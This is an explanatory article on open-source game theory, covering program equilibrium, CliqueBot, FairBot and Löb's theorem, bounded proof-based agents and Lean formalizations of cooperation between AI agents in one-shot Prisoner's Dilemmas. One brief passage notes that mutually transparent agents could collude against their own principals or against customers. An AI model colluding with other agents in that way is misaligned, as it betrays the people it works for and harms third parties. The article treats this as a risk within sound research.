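# Cooperation between AI agents with different goals and different code

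## Agents, principals and the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma

An AI agent is a software system that carries out tasks with little step-by-step supervision. Its *principal* is the person, firm or state on whose behalf it acts. When two principals each send an agent to deal with the other's, the result depends on both agents, and neither principal commands the other's. In an example from *MPAC* (2026), a proposed protocol for such meetings, nobody has the authority to settle a disagreement between Alice's agent and Bob's. Since the 1980s, researchers have asked whether programs in that position can still cooperate if they can inspect each other's workings before acting, which human negotiators mostly cannot do. The field is now often called *open-source game theory*, after open-source software, whose code anyone can read.

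Agents already deal with one another on behalf of their principals. According to PYMNTS's *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can't* (2026), companies' agents are negotiating supplier contracts. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a small market that the AI developer ran among its own staff. Agents running on the company's Claude models bought and sold belongings for 69 employees, striking 186 deals worth just over $4,000 without asking their principals for approval. Those agents haggled in ordinary language. The theory starts with a much simpler situation, in which two agents each make one decision without haggling.

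### Two firms and one deal

Suppose two delivery companies work in the same region. Firm A competes on speed, while Firm B competes on price and cares mostly about fuel. Each has a record of road delays that the other lacks, and each sends an AI agent to swap records once, after which the firms won't deal with each other again. An agent can hand over the full record (*cooperate*) or a useless old one (*defect*), and it learns what it received only after the swap. A firm loses 1 by giving up its full record and gains 3 by receiving the other firm's.

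A firm therefore gains 3 if the other agent cooperates and loses 1 if its own agent cooperates. The table lists Firm A's payoff first.

| | B's agent cooperates | B's agent defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A's agent cooperates** | 2, 2 | −1, 3 |
| **A's agent defects** | 3, −1 | 0, 0 |

If B's agent cooperates, Firm A gets 2 from cooperating and 3 from defecting. If B's agent defects, Firm A gets −1 from cooperating and 0 from defecting. Defection is better by 1 in both cases, because it saves the cost of the record and doesn't change what the other agent does. Game theorists say that defection *strictly dominates* cooperation. The same reasoning holds for Firm B, so both agents defect and each firm gets 0, although each would have got 2 if both agents had cooperated.

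This is the Prisoner's Dilemma, and "one-shot" means that the players meet only once. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, define it by a strict ordering of a player's payoffs, from highest to lowest: defecting against a cooperator, mutual cooperation, mutual defection, and cooperating against a defector. Here those payoffs are 3, 2, 0 and −1.

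The dilemma can arise without ill will between the principals. Conitzer and Oesterheld (2023), in *Foundations of Cooperative AI*, imagine two charitable funds under AI management, each with a last $10,000 to give away. Each fund values a dollar spent against global warming at 2 units and a dollar spent on cleaning its own town's streets at 3. If both give to the climate, each values the outcome at 40,000 units, and if both clean their own streets, at 30,000. If only one gives to the climate, it values the outcome at 20,000 and the other fund values it at 50,000. Street cleaning is the dominant choice, so both funds end up worse off by their own values than if both had given to the climate.

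The usual reply is that people meet again. In a repeated game, each player can cooperate until the other defects and then defect forever. If both care enough about the future, that threat keeps them cooperating. Conitzer and Oesterheld accept this but point out that some games, such as a nuclear war, have no second round. The delivery firms and the funds are set up to meet only once, so whatever makes their agents cooperate has to work within that meeting.

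### Some terms from game theory

A *best response* is an action that gives a player its highest payoff against a given action of the other player. A *Nash equilibrium* is a pair of actions in which each is a best response to the other, so neither player gains by changing its action alone. Mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium of the delivery firms' game. Players may also randomise, for instance by cooperating with probability one third. Game theorists call this a *mixed strategy* and judge it by its average payoff.

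An outcome is *Pareto-optimal* if no other outcome gives one player more without giving another less. Mutual defection is not Pareto-optimal, since mutual cooperation gives both firms more. Mutual cooperation is Pareto-optimal, but so is the outcome in which A's agent cooperates and B's defects, because any change that helps Firm A leaves Firm B with less than 3. An outcome can therefore be Pareto-optimal without being fair.

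A player's *minimax payoff* is the most it can secure when the other player tries to hold its payoff down. B's agent hurts Firm A most by defecting, and Firm A's best response is to defect too, which gives it 0. The same holds for Firm B, so both firms have a minimax payoff of 0. An outcome is *individually rational* if it gives every player at least its minimax payoff. Mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both individually rational. The outcome with payoffs 3 and −1 is not, because the firm that gets −1 could have got 0 by defecting.

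If the agents randomise, they can also reach average payoffs between these outcomes. For example, if A's agent always cooperates and B's cooperates a third of the time, Firm A averages 3 × ⅓ − 1 = 0 and Firm B averages 3 − ⅓, or about 2.67. This outcome is individually rational and Pareto-optimal, but Firm B gets all the gain from the deal.

A game is *symmetric* if the players have the same actions and swapping their roles swaps their payoffs. The delivery firms' game is symmetric, so an equal split of 2 each is an obvious target. Any other game is *asymmetric*. For example, if Firm A's record were worth 6 to Firm B rather than 3, the firms could disagree about which deal to aim for.

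### When principals submit programs

The *program game* is the standard model of agents that can read each other's code. *Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) set it out in the form that most later work uses. Each principal submits a program, which receives the other principal's program as input and returns an action. The principals then get the payoffs that those actions produce in the original game. The programs must be guaranteed to halt and return an action, and the principals can't replace them once they start reading each other.

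Tennenholtz traces the idea to John von Neumann's early work on computers, in which a program is both a set of instructions for a machine to follow and a file that another program, or the same one, can read. A human strategy does not also exist as a text that others can read.

Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, describe the arrangement as a lower game and an upper game. In the lower game, the agents choose whether to cooperate or defect. In the upper game, their designers, the principals, each choose an agent. A *program equilibrium* is a Nash equilibrium of the upper game, meaning a pair of submitted programs such that neither principal gains by submitting a different one.

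The argument for defection in the lower game holds the other agent's action fixed, but in the upper game a firm's choice of program can change what the other firm's program does. Suppose first that Firm B submits a program that always cooperates. Firm A's best response is a program that defects, for a payoff of 3, just as it would be if the programs couldn't read each other. Now suppose Firm B submits a program that cooperates only with programs it has found to cooperate with it, and assume for now that it can check this reliably. Firm A can no longer get 3. If it submits a program that will defect, Firm B's program defects too and Firm A gets 0. If it submits one that passes the check, it gets 2.

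Tennenholtz proved that the payoffs reachable in program equilibrium are exactly those that are individually rational and *feasible*, meaning that some choice of (possibly mixed) strategies produces them. Theorists call this type of result a *folk theorem*, after similar results about repeated games. For any such outcome between two players, each principal can submit a program that plays its part in that outcome if the other program is the expected one, and otherwise holds the other player down to its minimax payoff. A principal that submits anything else gets at most its minimax payoff, and the chosen outcome already gives it at least that much. Tennenholtz's programs recognise the expected program by comparing texts. Later writers call the simplest case, which cooperates only with an exact copy of itself, CliqueBot.

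The theorem covers mutual cooperation, but also the lopsided deal in which Firm A earns nothing on average. Duclaux and colleagues show that mutual defection is still an equilibrium too. If both programs ignore their input and always defect, neither can gain by cooperating, since the other never will. Inspection therefore makes cooperation possible but not the only stable result, and principals who each aim for a different equilibrium may not reach any of them.

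Conitzer and Oesterheld note that a program game assumes rational principals and does not address how the agent itself should think or learn once it meets another agent. The model therefore suits a firm choosing which software to deploy better than it suits an agent that must work out for itself, in the middle of a deal, what the other agent's code will do.

### What there is to inspect

People can only partly discern one another's intentions. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, lists ways they do this, including tone of voice, body language and facial expression, and ones that take more effort, such as contracts, treaties and audits. In the model, at least, programs can be fully transparent to each other.

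Evidence about a software agent takes several forms. One is source code, which contains the instructions a programmer wrote. In a neural network, most of what determines its behavior is in the *weights*, the numbers that training adjusts, and a principal can hand over a copy of these too. Tests provide a third kind of evidence, because one can copy a software agent, unlike a person, and run the copy in chosen conditions. Conitzer and Oesterheld imagine a financial regulator that places copies of trading agents in a simulated exchange to see whether they use a forbidden strategy. An agent in that exchange can't be sure whether its market is the real one.

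Institutions are more like software than individual people are. Critch and colleagues compare one program reading another's source code to one company reading another's bylaws, and Duclaux and colleagues extend the comparison to constitutions. Principals may also have their own reasons to publish their agents' code. Conitzer and Oesterheld suggest that a fund might publish its AI's code because donors demand it or because it hopes outsiders will find bugs.

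Full access is rare, however. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2023) gives this as one of its reasons for studying agents that see only a single number for how similar they are. An agent may be able to question the other without seeing its weights, or may know only that both come from the same family of models. Even an agent that has the other's weights may not understand them. In *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2025) warn that it may be difficult or impossible to prove anything about a large neural network's output.

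"Cooperation" in the Prisoner's Dilemma means only that the two players do better by their own payoffs, so it can harm others. Two pricing agents that learn to trust each other may gain at their customers' expense, and Levine adds that mutually transparent agents could collude against their own principals.

### Different goals, different code, different behaviour

Two agents can be unlike each other in three respects, and much confusion comes from treating them as one.

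*Goals* are what each agent is trying to bring about for its principal. Firm A's agent is after speed and Firm B's is after cheap fuel. Even agents with similar goals can fail to cooperate. Conitzer and Oesterheld describe two agents that jointly provide a service whose quality, from 0 to 7, equals the lower of the two levels they choose. Each agent values that quality, plus a bonus of 4 that goes to whichever chose the lower level, or is split if they tie. If both choose 7, each gets 9. But either agent can then get 10 by dropping to 6, which gives the other a reason to go lower still. In the only equilibrium, both choose 0 and each gets 2.

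*Code* is how an agent is written, including its weights if it has any. Different goals often lead to different code, and Conitzer and Oesterheld expect this of their two funds, since each fund's AI may contain parts specific to its own causes. But different goals don't always require different code. In two of the four runs of Anthropic's market, every agent ran on the same model, Claude Opus 4.5, while following instructions drawn from an interview with its own principal. Whether those agents had the same code depends on whether the prompt counts as code. Cooper and colleagues suggest that one might treat a language model's prompt as the program and the model as the machine that runs it. On that view, no two principals had submitted the same program. In Tennenholtz's construction, players with different interests do all submit an identical program, which looks up which player it is serving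 and acts accordingly.

*Behaviour* is what an agent does. Levine objects that CliqueBot refuses to cooperate with an agent that behaves identically but whose code is formatted differently or written in another programming language. Behaviour can also change with the code while the goal stays fixed, as happened in Anthropic's market. The same seller's broken folding bicycle went to the same buyer for $65 when Opus did the selling and for $38 when a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, did.

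A description of a program's behaviour must also specify the opponent, because a program may treat different opponents differently. A program that always cooperates and a program that cooperates only with cooperators will cooperate with each other, so an observer who saw only that meeting could not tell them apart. Against a program that always defects, the first gets −1 and the second gets 0. Firm A's payoff depends only on what B's program does against A's program, but knowing much more about B's program may help to predict that.

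Before it cooperates, an agent could check the other agent's code, goals or behaviour, but each check has a drawback. Identical code is the easiest to verify, but two firms with different suppliers will rarely have it. Shared goals are neither necessary for cooperation, as the delivery firms show, nor sufficient, as the two agents providing one service show. The payoffs depend on behaviour, but each agent's behaviour may depend on the other's, and neither has acted yet when the agents check.

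An imperfect check can still deter defection. Suppose Firm A's program cooperates with any program that passes its check and defects otherwise, and that honest programs, which cooperate in return, always pass. A defecting program that passes with probability *f* earns its principal 3*f* on average, while an honest one earns 2, so Firm B has no reason to submit a defector as long as *f* is at most two thirds. Wrongly rejecting honest programs weakens the deterrent. If they pass only half the time, an honest program earns its principal at most 1 on average, and a defector that passes more than a third of the time earns more.

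## The case for checking that the code is identical

Checking that the code is identical never accepts a defector, but it rejects every cooperative program that is written differently. The main argument for using the test anyway is that it is simple.

### From identical reasoners to identical programs

The idea grew out of an older argument about people. In the 1960s Anatol Rapoport argued that two rational players who know each other to be rational should cooperate even in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma. Howard (1988), in *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, compares such players to two good students working on the same sum, who will necessarily get the same answer. If their choices have to match, either both cooperate or both defect, and both players prefer mutual cooperation. But real players rarely know that they reason alike, and a player who merely assumes it may cooperate with a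 defector.

Programs can check that their code is identical instead of assuming it. According to Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, the game theorist Ken Binmore suggested in the 1980s that players modelled as computers could exchange numbers encoding their programs before they play, though he still thought cooperation irrational. Preston McAfee, in a 1984 technical report, and Howard each described a program that cooperates if and only if the other program's text is identical to its own. Howard also wrote a demonstration in BASIC that printed "Same Program" when it received its own text and "Different Program" otherwise, as van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge (2013) recount in *Program equilibrium—a program reasoning approach*.

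*Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* credits Ariel Rubinstein with a folk theorem for such games in 1998. In 2004, Tennenholtz arrived at the same program and showed that two copies of it form what he called a program equilibrium. Barasz and colleagues later named the program CliqueBot, after the clique of its copies.

### Why two copies form an equilibrium

CliqueBot takes a few lines:

```
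CliqueBot(other_program):
    if other_program == my_program:
        return Cooperate
    else:
        return Defect
```

Here `my_program` stands for CliqueBot's own text, which Tennenholtz's programming language supplies as a built-in variable. In other languages, a program can rebuild its own text by a trick called *quining*. It quotes everything except the quotation itself, then inserts the quotation into the gap to get the full text. The gap is needed because a quotation of the whole text would have to contain itself.

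Suppose both delivery firms submit CliqueBot. The texts match, so both agents cooperate and each firm gets 2. Now suppose Firm B submits a different program, Q. Firm A's CliqueBot finds a mismatch and defects, so Firm B gets 0 if Q defects, −1 if Q cooperates and something in between if Q randomises. Switching to Q therefore lowers Firm B's payoff by at least 2. The firms' payoffs are symmetric, so the same holds for Firm A, and it is an equilibrium for both firms to submit CliqueBot.

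This proof assumes nothing about what Q does or how it works, so it holds even if Q is deceptive or too complicated for anyone to understand. The comparison takes at most one step per character, so it always finishes. CliqueBot is also *unexploitable*, which Barasz and colleagues define as never cooperating with an opponent that defects. It cooperates only with a copy of itself, which cooperates back. These are practical advantages for agents built on large neural networks, since checking that two files of weights are identical is routine.

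Howard anticipated the objection that two players with the same program are effectively one individual and so aren't really playing a Prisoner's Dilemma. But the players in the program game are the firms, not the programs, and each firm would still prefer a payoff of 3 to one of 2. Two agents with the same code also don't have to do the same thing.

### Tennenholtz's folk theorem

Tennenholtz's folk theorem covers every individually rational outcome by adding to CliqueBot a part for each player in the agreed deal and a punishment for each player that submits any other program.

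Take the asymmetric version of the firms' game, in which Firm A's record is worth 6 to Firm B. Mutual cooperation now gives Firm A 2 and Firm B 5. Suppose the firms settle on an equal split instead. If B's agent always cooperates and A's cooperates with probability 4/7, Firm A averages 3 − 4/7 and Firm B averages 6 × 4/7 − 1, which both come to about 2.43. Each firm submits this text:

```
EqualSplit(other_program, my_role):
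    if other_program != my_program:
        return Defect
    if my_role == "Firm A":
        return Cooperate with probability 4/7, otherwise Defect
    else:
        return Cooperate
```

If both firms submit this program, each averages 2.43. If one firm submits anything else, the other's program defects, and the firm that deviated gets at most 0. Replacing 4/7 with 1 gives a program that sustains the payoffs 2 and 5 in the same way, and the same method works for any other combination of strategies that gives both firms at least 0. No equilibrium can give a firm less than 0, because a firm can always secure its minimax payoff by submitting a program that ignores its input and, in this game, defects.

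In other games the punishment may be a mixed strategy, and it may depend on which player deviated. With more than two players, Tennenholtz's program includes a table of how each player punishes each possible deviator. It compares the program texts in order and punishes the first player whose text doesn't match. If Firms 1 and 3 both deviate, the rest punish only Firm 1, so the construction protects against a single deviator but not against a group. Tennenholtz uses a language without loops, so every program returns an action, and gives anyone who submits a malformed program a payoff worse than any in the game.

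The theorem shows that a suitable text exists for each deal, but the firms still have to agree on that text beforehand. Suppose Firm A submits the program with 4/7 and Firm B submits the one with 1. Both agents defect because the texts differ by one number, even though either deal would leave both firms well above 0. Even firms that want the same deal can write it in infinitely many ways, and each version cooperates only with exact copies of itself.

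### One added space

Howard had already noticed that extra spaces in the source code would make a player a different "type", even though in most languages they don't change what the program does. Suppose Firm B's supplier translates CliqueBot faithfully into another programming language. Each firm's program compares the other's source code with its own, finds a mismatch and defects. Both firms get 0, as they would if both had set out to cheat. Barasz and colleagues liken a population of such programs to an all-out war between incompatible cliques. *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) calls the exact-copy equilibrium "fragile and unlikely to be realized in practice".

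Differences in spacing are easy to handle, because a program can strip out spaces and programmers' comments before it compares code. This is safe as long as the clean-up never makes two programs that behave differently look the same. Any program that then matches CliqueBot also behaves like CliqueBot, and so cooperates with it.

Differences in goals are harder to remove. Firm A's agent must prioritize speed and Firm B's must prioritize fuel, and if those priorities are written into the programs, the texts differ for a legitimate reason. The firms could put both sets of priorities into one common text and let each agent look up its role, as Tennenholtz's program does. But each firm would then have to show the other its priorities in advance, and both would have to replace their programs whenever either firm's priorities changed.

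Another fix is to give each program a list of approved texts. Barasz and colleagues object that people then have to do all the relevant reasoning beforehand, including checking that every program on the list would cooperate back. Lists are also awkward to maintain, because adding an entry changes the program's own text, and any program that had approved the old version will reject the new one.

### Comparing behaviour instead of text

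A more ambitious fix is to cooperate with any program that behaves the same way, even if its code is different. Van der Hoek and colleagues distinguish a program's text from the function it computes, meaning the action it returns for each text it might receive. Many texts can compute the same function. But whether two arbitrary programs compute the same function is *undecidable*, so no procedure can answer the question correctly in every case.

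The proof is by contradiction. Suppose there were a checker that could always tell whether two programs behave alike against every opponent. Take any program M, and build from it a program T that works as follows:

1. T counts the characters in its opponent's text.
2. T runs M for that many steps.
3. T defects if M has stopped by then, and cooperates otherwise.

T always returns an action, so a firm could legally submit it. If M runs forever, T cooperates with everyone. If M stops after 1,000 steps, T defects against every opponent whose text has 1,000 characters or more. The checker could therefore determine whether M ever stops by comparing T with a program that always cooperates. But Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can determine this for every M, so the checker can't exist.

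Despite this result, a checker can recognise many equivalent pairs and treat the rest as different. In a sufficiently restricted language, it may be able to classify every pair correctly. Firm A also needs to know only what B's program does against A's.

Van der Hoek and colleagues base their alternative on this narrower question. In their model, a program is a small decision tree whose branches have conditions such as "the other player cooperates". They evaluate these conditions by *model checking*, an automated way of testing whether a system satisfies a logical statement. Two programs can therefore still cooperate when their wording differs, for example when one uses "if the other player cooperates" and the other uses "unless the other player fails to cooperate".

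The difficulty is that each agent's action now depends on the other's. Van der Hoek and colleagues call an outcome *coherent* if every action in it satisfies the condition attached to it. If each agent cooperates exactly when the other does, mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both coherent. If A's agent wants to match B's choice and B's agent wants to do the opposite of A's, no outcome is coherent. They prove that exactly one coherent outcome exists when the dependencies contain no loop. But two agents whose present choices depend on each other form a loop, and this is the case that matters for a one-shot deal. Even deciding whether a coherent outcome exists is NP-complete, meaning as hard as any problem whose solutions are quick to check.

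Barasz and colleagues object that when there are several coherent outcomes, or none, the method isn't an algorithm an agent could follow. Their own programs cooperate when they find a proof that the opponent will, which selects cooperation when several outcomes are coherent. CliqueBot never has to select among coherent outcomes, because both programs' texts are fixed before either agent acts.

### Sharing only a module

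A defender of the exact-code test can reply that the firms don't need identical programs, only an identical part that makes this one decision. Each firm puts the same module at the start of its program and writes the rest as it likes:

```
SharedModule(other_program):
    if other_program begins with the text of SharedModule:
        return Cooperate
    else:
        return OwnCode(other_program)
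```

Two programs that begin with this module cooperate, whatever else they contain. Firm A can fill `OwnCode` with rules about speed, and Firm B can fill it with rules about fuel. The test is still a comparison of texts that takes little compute, and later updates to `OwnCode` don't break it. This answers most of the fragility objection.

The rest of the program still matters, though. If Firm A's `OwnCode` always defects, Firm B gets 2 with the module and at most 0 without it, so including it is a best response. If Firm A's `OwnCode` cooperates with programs that lack the module, Firm B can leave the module out, defect and get 3 instead of 2.

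The module must also decide the program's final action. A program could include the module but never run it, or run it and then override its answer, so the test looks for the module at the very beginning of the program and lets it return the action directly. The module's instructions also need a fixed meaning, since different machines can interpret the same instructions differently.

In a real deal, the module also has to control every step from the decision to the delivery of the data, including which file is sent and whether it is complete. Otherwise, the module could return "Cooperate" while `OwnCode` sends the useless old record. Each addition ties the module more closely to the firms' own systems, where the firms are most likely to differ. A module that is small in the abstract game could become a large piece of shared software.

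Using the same AI model is not enough either, because each principal's instructions can change what its agent does. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* suggests that agents might see that their policies came from the same code base. They could then follow a looser rule of cooperating with agents that are similar enough, but this rule doesn't provide the kind of guarantee that CliqueBot does.

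Someone then has to choose the module. This should be easy in the symmetric game, because a trade association or software supplier could publish one, and each firm would get 2 by adopting it and 0 if they failed to agree. When the payoffs are unequal, whoever writes the module also picks the deal. If Firm A's record is worth 6 to Firm B, Firm A prefers the module with 4/7, which raises its payoff from 2 to 2.43. Firm B prefers the module with 1, which gives it 5. If each firm insists on its own module, they are two cliques again. A program could accept both modules, but the firms would then need a common rule for which one applies.

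Parties that otherwise differ already share one text when they sign a contract. *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency* describes legal contracts as conditional commitments, in which each side's promise to honour the contract depends on the other's. It also gives the less comforting example of sellers who promise to match their competitors' prices. In some markets, these promises make the monopoly price the dominant choice for every seller.

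## The case for proving how the other agent will behave

A shared module and a contract both require the two sides to adopt the same text. A program that can prove theorems about code doesn't need a common text, because it can work out from the other program's code what that program will do. Barasz and colleagues call the simplest such program FairBot:

```
FairBot(other_program):
    if Peano Arithmetic proves "other_program cooperates with FairBot":
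        return Cooperate
    else:
        return Defect
```

Peano Arithmetic is a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. Because numbers can encode programs and proofs, its theorems can also describe what a program returns or whether a proof exists. FairBot cooperates only when there is a proof in Peano Arithmetic that the other program cooperates too. If Peano Arithmetic proves only true statements, which few mathematicians doubt, then FairBot is unexploitable, meaning it never cooperates with a program that defects against it.

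FairBot cooperates with a program that always cooperates and defects against one that always defects. It also cooperates with another FairBot, though this is harder to predict. Suppose both delivery firms submit FairBot, so that each firm's program cooperates only if it can prove that the other's does. Mutual cooperation would fit these rules, but mutual defection seems to fit them too. A proof of cooperation would apparently have to show that Firm A's program proves that Firm B's program proves that Firm A's program proves something, and so on forever. When Critch and colleagues asked about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty what would happen in a version of this case, about 95% expected the programs to find no proof and defect.

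### Löb's theorem

The reason is a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. Write ⊢ X for "Peano Arithmetic proves X", and □X for the arithmetical sentence "a proof of X exists". Löb's theorem is then:

If ⊢ □X → X, then ⊢ X.

In words, if the system can prove "if X is provable, then X is true", then it can prove X. An essay in Inference explains why this is surprising. If the axioms are sound, everything provable is true, so □X → X is true for every X. Yet the system can prove □X → X only when it can also prove X. For example, if it could prove "if 1 = 0 is provable, then 1 = 0", it could also prove that 1 = 0.

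For the two FairBots, let A be the sentence "Firm A's program cooperates" and B the sentence "Firm B's program cooperates". Barasz and colleagues reason as follows:

1. Firm B's program cooperates if there is a proof that Firm A's does, so ⊢ □A → B. In the same way, ⊢ □B → A.
2. Together these give ⊢ (□A and □B) → (A and B).
3. Anyone with a proof of "A and B" also has a proof of each half, so ⊢ □(A and B) → (□A and □B).
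4. Steps 2 and 3 give ⊢ □(A and B) → (A and B). If mutual cooperation is provable, it happens.
5. By Löb's theorem, ⊢ A and B.

So a proof of mutual cooperation exists. Each program proves that the other will cooperate, and so both cooperate. Vladimir Slepnev first proved this result, in an unpublished draft.

The argument avoids the endless regress because the proof of Löb's theorem uses a sentence that refers to itself. Let Ψ be the sentence "if Ψ is provable, then X". The proof, which Critch and colleagues outline for the case where X is mutual cooperation, has four steps:

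1. If Ψ is provable, X is provable too. Anyone with a proof of Ψ can also prove that Ψ is provable, and X follows from those two facts.
2. By assumption, X is true if it is provable. So if Ψ is provable, X is true.
3. The conclusion of step 2 is Ψ itself, so Ψ now has a proof.
4. Since Ψ is provable, X follows by step 2.

No similar argument leads the FairBots to defect, because only a proof of cooperation triggers anything in their code.

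### Why the code can differ

The derivation relies on one fact about each program, that it cooperates if there is a proof that the other does. Step 1 still holds if Firm B's supplier writes its FairBot in another programming language and surrounds it with rules about fuel. According to Barasz and colleagues, the two programs can search for proofs in different formal systems, including systems that contradict each other, as long as both systems can prove everything that some suitable common system proves.

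FairBot belongs to a broader class called *modal agents*, whose actions depend only on what is provable about how the opponent acts towards them and towards certain simpler programs. If Peano Arithmetic proves that two opponents behave alike against everyone, a modal agent treats them alike. Its criterion is therefore based on behaviour, unlike CliqueBot's. This is consistent with the result that no checker can always tell whether two programs are equivalent, because FairBot needs a proof about only one action of one program and defects if no such proof exists.

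In a workshop version of the same paper, LaVictoire and colleagues (2014) present this as cooperation without the prior coordination that identical programs require. The firms don't have to agree on a text, but each must have chosen a program that responds to proofs, and they must mean the same thing by "cooperate". The choice of formal system can also matter more than the examples suggest. *Comparing Payor & Löb*, a 2025 forum post, warns that changing the strength of the participants' proof systems can enable or prevent this kind of cooperation, even if everyone considers both systems sound.

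### PrudentBot

FairBot cooperates with CooperateBot, the program that always cooperates, so it scores 2 when it could have scored 3 by defecting. Barasz and colleagues argue against seeing this as a virtue, because many things in the world behave like CooperateBot without deserving anything in return. Their example is a cold virus that could mutate into something worse but doesn't, and nobody would reward the virus for that by infecting their friends.

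PrudentBot cooperates only if it can prove that the opponent cooperates with PrudentBot and defects against DefectBot, which always defects. PrudentBot cooperates with itself and with FairBot, defects against CooperateBot, and cannot be exploited.

PrudentBot needs a stronger proof system to check the condition about DefectBot. To show that FairBot defects against DefectBot, PrudentBot must show that FairBot will find no proof of the false sentence "DefectBot cooperates". If Peano Arithmetic were inconsistent, it would prove every sentence, including that one, so PrudentBot has to rely on the consistency of Peano Arithmetic, which Peano Arithmetic cannot prove. Barasz and colleagues therefore add its consistency as an extra axiom for this one search.

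PrudentBot has to check how its opponent acts toward a third program, such as DefectBot. FairBot and CooperateBot both provably cooperate with a program that cooperates with FairBot, so a modal agent that checks only how its opponent acts toward it can't tell them apart. But no modal agent does best against every opponent. Barasz and colleagues show that for any two modal agents that ever act differently, some third modal agent cooperates with one and defects against the other.

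### Searches with a limit

FairBot can't run as written, because its search for a proof has no length limit and never ends if no proof exists. A real program has to limit the length of the proofs it searches, and a proof that the programs cooperate then has to fit within their limits.

Critch (2016) proved a version of Löb's theorem for programs with limited proof budgets. Let p(k) be a statement about programs with proof budget k. Suppose the proof system can show, for all large k, that if p(k) has a proof of at most k characters, then p(k) is true. Then p(k) has a proof of at most k characters once k is large enough. Roughly speaking, a single general argument covers every k, and applying it to a particular budget only requires writing out that number. A budget of a million characters takes only seven digits to write, so as k grows, the budget soon exceeds the length of the proof.

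Critch and colleagues apply this theorem to several programs. DUPOC, short for "defect unless proof of cooperation", is FairBot with a proof budget. Two DUPOCs with the same large budget cooperate, by the argument given for FairBot.

CUPOD, or "cooperate unless proof of defection", searches for a proof that the opponent defects, and cooperates if it finds none. It never defects against a program that cooperates, but two CUPODs with large budgets both defect. If mutual defection has a short enough proof, both programs find it and defect, and by the bounded theorem this implies that such a proof exists. With a budget of only ten characters, CUPOD cooperates even with DefectBot, because a proof that DefectBot defects is longer than that. With a budget of a billion characters, it finds the proof and defects.

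CIMCIC, or "cooperate if my cooperation implies cooperation", searches for a proof of "if I cooperate, the opponent cooperates". Given a proof that both cooperate, two CIMCICs could each derive this condition in a few more lines, and would then cooperate. Mutual cooperation is again a statement that would be true if it were provable, so two CIMCICs cooperate instead of waiting for each other indefinitely. CIMCIC and DUPOC cooperate for the same reason.

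The result also doesn't require certainty. Critch and colleagues define a version of DUPOC that cooperates with probability *q* if it proves that its opponent cooperates with probability at least *q*. When two of these agents meet, both cooperate with probability at least 2*q* − 1. If *q* is 0.9, this probability is at least 0.8.

### Rewarding cooperation that is easy to verify

DUPOC gives Firm B a reason to submit a program that cooperates and to make its cooperation easy to prove. If Firm B's supplier writes tangled code that would cooperate, DUPOC may run out of budget before it finds a proof. It then defects, and Firm B gets −1 instead of the 2 it would have got from a clearly written program with the same behaviour. DUPOC also cooperates with a broad class of programs that cooperate with any program whose cooperation is easy to verify. Critch and colleagues suggest that the presence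 of DUPOCs could therefore push a whole population towards readable code.

They extend the idea to institutions with a document they call a *cooperative affidavit*. Two institutions first change their policies, staff and culture so that each will cooperate once it knows that the other will. Each then inspects the other, and both sign a document with the inspection records attached. The document makes this argument:

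1. The document and its records amount to a prediction that both institutions will cooperate.
2. Members of both can read it, and can therefore tell that the other institution will cooperate.
3. Each institution's policy is to cooperate once it has concluded that the other will.
4. Therefore both will cooperate.

The affidavit triggers policies that already exist. It adds no penalty for defecting, so it isn't a contract. Critch and colleagues also advise institutions that expect to become more transparent to switch from cooperating by default to cooperating only when they have evidence that the other side will cooperate. Otherwise, two CUPOD-like institutions could reason their way to mutual defection as they learn more about each other.

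The comparison is imperfect because a sound proof system can't prove that a defector will cooperate, while officials can believe an affidavit from an institution that has only pretended to change its policies. Most of the protection therefore comes from the inspection. Barasz and colleagues do not consider it straightforward to apply their theorems to governments and corporations.

### Machine-checked results

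Proofs about programs that reason about each other are easy to get wrong by hand, so researchers have begun to write them in Lean, a programming language in which a small, trusted piece of software checks every step. *Proving Your Way to Cooperation*, a paper at the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, covers nine programs with manually written proofs. In November 2026, Duclaux and colleagues published a larger formalization with about 159,000 lines of Lean. AI agents running on Anthropic's Claude models wrote most of it in about two months. To trust the results, a reader needs to examine only ten definitions, because Lean checks the rest.

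About 96,000 of those lines prove Critch's assumption that a proof system can verify its own proofs with a limited increase in length. The bounded version of Löb's theorem and the cooperation of two DUPOCs therefore hold for a specific proof system without that assumption.

The formalization also settles what happens when DUPOC meets CUPOD. Critch and colleagues had conjectured that DUPOC defects and CUPOD cooperates, but they saw a gap in the argument for this. The two programs look the same except that "cooperate" and "defect" are swapped, which suggests that they must do opposite things. Since DUPOC is unexploitable, it would have to be the one that defects. The gap is that swapping the two words in the programs does not swap them inside the proof checker.

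Duclaux and colleagues closed the gap by designing a proof system that treats the two actions symmetrically. Its axioms state that one action has the code 0 and the other the code 1, but not which is which. Swapping the two actions throughout any proof gives another valid proof of the same length. The searches of DUPOC and CUPOD therefore succeed or fail together, so the programs take opposite actions, and the outcome is (defect, cooperate) at every budget.

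This table gives the outcomes for large, equal budgets, with the row program's action first.

| | DUPOC | CUPOD | CIMCIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| **DUPOC** | cooperate, cooperate | defect, cooperate | cooperate, cooperate |
| **CUPOD** | cooperate, defect | defect, defect | unsettled |
| **CIMCIC** | cooperate, cooperate | unsettled | cooperate, cooperate |

A firm that submits CUPOD against DUPOC thus gets −1, even though its program is short, readable and cooperative. DUPOC cooperates only if it can prove within its budget that the other program will cooperate, and readable code alone doesn't guarantee that it will find a proof.

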